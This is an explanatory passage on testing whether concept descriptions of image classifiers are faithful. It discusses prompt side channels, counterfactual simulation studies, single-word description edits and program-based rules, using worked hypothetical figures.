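With a large vision-language model, the most likely other source is the prompt. A researcher shows the model some examples, asks for a rule, and then asks it to apply the rule in the same conversation. The examples are still in the prompt, so the model can compare each new image with them.

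For example, when its programs fail, the solver by Langenfeld and colleagues gives a model the rule along with five positive and five negative drawings, and prompts it for a label "taking all prior information into consideration". Suppose the rule is "a triangle is above a circle", and the triangle is also the larger shape in all five positive drawings. The model may reject a drawing whose triangle is small, and a person who has only the rule cannot know why.

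To test for this side channel, researchers can swap the examples while keeping the description fixed. They prepare two support sets that fit the rule equally well but differ in an incidental way. In one set the triangle is always larger than the circle, and in the other it is always smaller. The model labels the same test images with each set in the prompt. It also labels them twice with the same set, because many models change some answers from run to run.

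In a hypothetical test with 200 images, repeating the prompt changes 8 labels (4%) and swapping the examples changes 34 (17%). The 13-point difference suggests that the examples directly influence the labels. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of no influence, because the test covers only the properties that differed between the two sets of examples.

A harsher version pairs the description of one concept with examples of another. Each test image fits one concept but not the other, so every label matches either the description or the examples. The percentages below are also invented.

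| Examples in the prompt | Description in the prompt | Labels that follow rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Rule A | 92% |
| Rule B | Rule A | 61% |
| Rule A | Rule B | 41% |
| Rule B | Rule B | 9% |

Changing the description moves the labels by 51 or 52 points, and changing the examples moves them by 31 or 32. This model relies mostly on the description, but the description is far from a bottleneck. If it were one, changing the examples would have no effect. The mismatched prompts are contradictory, which may make a model behave unusually, so the gentler swap is also worth running.

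Starting a new conversation that contains only the description and the test image prevents anything else in the earlier conversation from influencing the label. It also creates a different classifier, which may be less accurate. Researchers then need to measure the new classifier's accuracy and have people predict its labels instead of the old ones.

### Test images that cannot tell two rules apart

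Even with every side channel closed, agreement doesn't show which property of the image the classifier responds to. Suppose its description is "there is a red shape", and the test has 50 images with a red circle and 50 with a blue square. People using the description say yes to the red circles and no to the blue squares. A classifier that responds only to circles, whatever their colour, gives the same labels, so agreement is 100% and would stay at 100% with a thousand more images of the same two kinds.

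Separating the two rules takes images in which colour and shape come apart, namely red squares and blue circles:

| What the classifier responds to | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle | Agreement with people on the new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | yes | no | 100% |
| Circle | yes | no | no | yes | 0% |
| Red and circle together | yes | no | no | no | 50% |
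| Either red or circle | yes | no | yes | yes | 50% |

All four classifiers agree perfectly with people on the original images. The new images show that one classifier works as described, and the separate answers for red squares and blue circles distinguish the two that score 50%.

Each new image should differ from an original in only one property. If the new red squares are also smaller than the original red circles, size becomes another possible explanation. It helps to list the properties of the images in the pool beforehand and count how often each occurs without the others. ShapeWorld has eight colours and eight shapes, so if a generator combines them at random, only one red shape in eight is a circle, and a large test set will contain plenty of red shapes that aren't circles and circles that aren't red. Properties are harder to separate in photographs. For example, bright yellow plumage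 and a goldfinch's shape usually occur together, so a researcher may have to look for goldfinches in their dull winter plumage or edit the colour of a photograph.

These images show what the classifier responds to, but not whether the description influences its responses. A classifier that responds to red would get a perfect score on this test even if it never received its description.

### Predicting how an output will change

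Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a task in which people edit an input to change a model's output. Hase and Bansal made it easier to run at scale in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In their version, called counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output for it, and an edited copy of the input, then predicts the model's output for the copy. The person does this for up to 32 inputs, then repeats the task with an explanation of each original output.

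*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) expresses a similar two-phase design for language models in symbols. Applied to an image x, the classifier's label y, an edited image x′ and a description w, the two predictions are

without the description: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

with the description: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, w, x′)

P is the person or model making the prediction. Only w differs between the two phases, so an improvement from ŷ₁ to ŷ₂ is credited to the description, apart from any practice effect.

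Because people are tempted to predict that an edit won't change the model's output, Hase and Bansal chose edits that each had a 50% chance of leaving it the same. Always predicting "no change" would therefore be right about half the time. Without explanations, people were right 63.13% of the time. The clearest improvement came with a model that classifies an input by its most similar stored example and shows that example as the explanation. These explanations raised accuracy by 9.53 points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.55. In forward simulation, they lowered accuracy by 2.64 points, well within the margin of error.

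Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input, but the evidence for any benefit is thin. They tested five methods in two kinds of test, and the best result had a p-value of 0.032. If none of the methods worked and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that low would turn up about 28% of the time.

One of their failures shows that an explanation needs to cover cases where its condition isn't met in order to predict changes. The model rated a film review as positive, and according to an explanation method, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet". The model's rating changed to negative, but only 7 of 13 answers from people who had seen an explanation of some kind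 predicted this. A concept description avoids the problem if people know to treat it as a complete rule, under which an image that fits belongs to the concept and any other image does not, so the instructions should include this.

The kind of edit matters as much as the explanation. Hong and Roth changed yes-or-no questions in seven ways. Before people saw an explanation, their accuracy ranged from 36% for questions that reversed an underlying assumption to 82% for questions that exchanged quantifiers, such as "all" for "some". Depending on the kind of edit, explanations changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. An average over all edits would depend heavily on the mix of kinds, so an image test should report results for changes of colour, shape and position separately.

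Edited inputs can also look unnatural. Hase and Bansal accept this because a model will do something with such inputs, and they want to assess all of its possible behaviour. That is a good argument for using these inputs to find out what rule a classifier follows, but it is less convincing for estimating how often people will predict the classifier correctly in ordinary use, so the two results belong in separate rows.

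### Changing one word of the description

A bottleneck classifier takes the description as an input, so researchers can run a more direct experiment by editing the description and leaving the images alone. For "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", they might change "semicircle" to "cross", run the classifier again on the same images, and record which labels flip. They must keep the same weights and prevent the classifier from choosing a new description from the support set.

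People see both sentences and predict which labels will flip. Images on which they agreed with the classifier before the edit work best, because a flip then has the same direction for the person and the classifier. Asking directly about the change is also better than comparing a person's labels for the two sentences, because someone who makes independent slips on 13% of images would appear to change their answer on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the images that the edit does not affect.

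Suppose people predict 60 flips in 100 images. The classifier flips 45 of those 60 labels and 10 of the other 40:

| | Label flips | Label stays the same | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People predict a flip | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| People predict no flip | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The classifier flipped 55 of the 100 labels, so the text affects how it labels images. If the flips had nothing to do with the word's meaning, both rates should be about 55%. Instead they differ by 50 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points if the images are independent. This difference indicates that the classifier uses the word at least partly as people do.

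Comparing the two rates also distinguishes the failures described earlier:

| How the classifier treats the description | Flip rate where people predict a flip | Flip rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the words as people do | near 100% | near 0% |
| Responds to the words but not to their meaning | for example 30% | about the same |
| Never receives the description | 0% | 0% |

Researchers can detect a description that has no effect by counting flips, which doesn't require human participants. They need participants only to measure the difference between the rates.

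**A paraphrase** shows how much the wording affects the labels when the meaning stays the same. "A red semicircle is to the left of a red shape" should flip no labels. Suppose it flips 20 of the 100. A classifier that applied "cross" perfectly but reversed a random fifth of its labels after any rewording would flip 80% of the labels that people expected to flip and 20% of the others. The observed rates of 75% and 25% are close to that, so the main problem would be instability, not a misunderstood word. If the paraphrase flips only 2 labels, instability can't explain the observed rates, and the classifier probably uses "semicircle" or "cross" in its own way. A paraphrase also tests for the private code described earlier, since a code that depends on exact wording would stop working.

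**Negating a description** should flip every label. A classifier given "no red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" may still accept the same images as before if it responds mainly to which shapes the sentence names. Similarly, Roth and colleagues note that CLIP's tendency to treat text as an unordered bag of words may have affected their results.

Negation is a fair test only if the classifier's training captions included negative sentences. Otherwise, replacing "right" with "left" is better, although this should flip the classifier's answer only for images that contain the two shapes in one order and not the other. For both edits, researchers should report flips separately for images that the classifier first accepted and first rejected. A classifier that rejects every image when given a sentence it can't interpret will flip its answer for all of the accepted images and none of the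 rejected ones. If it had first accepted half of the images, its overall flip rate would be 50%, which would look like partial understanding.

Most random ShapeWorld pictures contain neither a red semicircle nor a red cross, so the edit should not affect them, and anyone who predicts "no change" will usually be right. The test needs enough images with a red shape to the right of one of these, and few with both. It also needs many descriptions, because a hundred images with one edit show only how the classifier treats one pair of words.

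Menon and Vondrick report a similar intervention, editing the phrases for some categories to reduce bias in the results. This suggests that meaningful edits can shift labels in the intended direction, even in the kind of classifier that did equally well with random text. Comparing the new labels with people's predictions would show whether the edits changed the labels of the right images.

### Whether simulatability is a kind of faithfulness

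Researchers disagree about what a good simulation score proves, and Hong and Roth's paper contains both views. It follows Chen and colleagues in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. But it also states that an explanation can improve people's predictions while being post-hoc, or persuasive rather than diagnostic, and that the results don't show that the explanations faithfully describe the model's internal process.

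The case for treating simulatability as faithfulness is that a false account of a classifier should lead people to a wrong prediction somewhere in a wide enough range of inputs. Hase and Bansal go further and regard the ability to predict a model's behaviour as a sign that a person understands why it produces its outputs.

The opposing view is that simulatability measures only usefulness. The goldfinch caption supports this view well, because people used it to predict labels that it played no part in producing. Such a caption can still help a birdwatcher who wants to know which photographs an app will label as goldfinches and may not care how the app works.

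Much of the disagreement depends on which images the test includes. "There is a red shape" perfectly predicted the output of a classifier that detected circles until a blue circle appeared. Agreement on ordinary images therefore supports the modest claim that the description is useful for such images. Agreement on images for which the description and its most plausible alternatives predict different classifications is evidence that the description correctly states the classifier's rule, which can reasonably be called a form of faithfulness.

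A post-hoc description could state the rule correctly and predict every label, including those of edited images, and still not be causally faithful as defined at the start, because editing the description would not change the labels. In a bottleneck, the description affects the labels by design, but only as an input to f, so the open question is whether f interprets the words as people do. Human agreement gives some evidence on this, and the intervention test addresses it most directly.

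### Replacing the sentence with a program

Langenfeld and colleagues argue that programs provide a verifiable link between rule and label, which sentences lack. Anyone can rerun a program, inspect its intermediate steps, and see where it went wrong. This is an advantage over a sentence, for which the only comparable check is an experiment.

One of their sample programs, meant to find three points in a line, has an adjustable setting for "slope tolerance", which a comment describes as the permitted difference between slopes. No line of the program uses this setting. Reading the code is therefore enough to discover that the comment is a small post-hoc description with no effect on the output.

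However, the program's instructions, which determine the label, may not match the English rule. Another sample program, for a puzzle about whether the total length of the lines is large or small, traces the outer edge of each line and divides the edge's length by two. This works for an open line, whose edge runs along both sides. For a closed loop, the program traces only the outside, so a circle counts for about half as much as an open curve of the same length. A person who follows the English rule will disagree with the program about some drawings that contain loops.

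A program can pass the solver's check, which requires nine correct labels out of ten, even if it measures something irrelevant. If the measurement puts the ten example drawings in random order, a well-chosen threshold gives nine or more correct labels for 10 of the 252 possible arrangements of positive and negative drawings, or about 4%. The solver tries up to ten programs for a rule and keeps those with the highest score. It therefore drops a program that gets nine right if a correct program gets all ten, but it keeps one that also gets all ten right by luck.

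The argument is weakest when the program depends on visual components that nobody can inspect. The sample programs work on black-and-white drawings, where they can separate dark pixels from light ones and trace outlines with standard image-processing functions. To find a goldfinch in a photograph, a program would almost certainly call a neural network, and its code might amount to "answer yes if the goldfinch detector finds anything". Anyone could check how the code turns the detector's output into a label, but the detector itself might respond to any small bird on a thistle, so all the uncertainty about the original classifier would remain, now inside the detector.

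A program can narrow down what people need to test. For "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", code can check the colour from the pixels and the position from the coordinates, so only "semicircle" depends on an opaque detector. Researchers can have people label images for that one word, including shapes likely to confuse the detector, such as half-ellipses, and compare their answers with its output. Researchers don't need a human test for "to the right of", because they can read the comparison in the code and reverse it to see which labels change.
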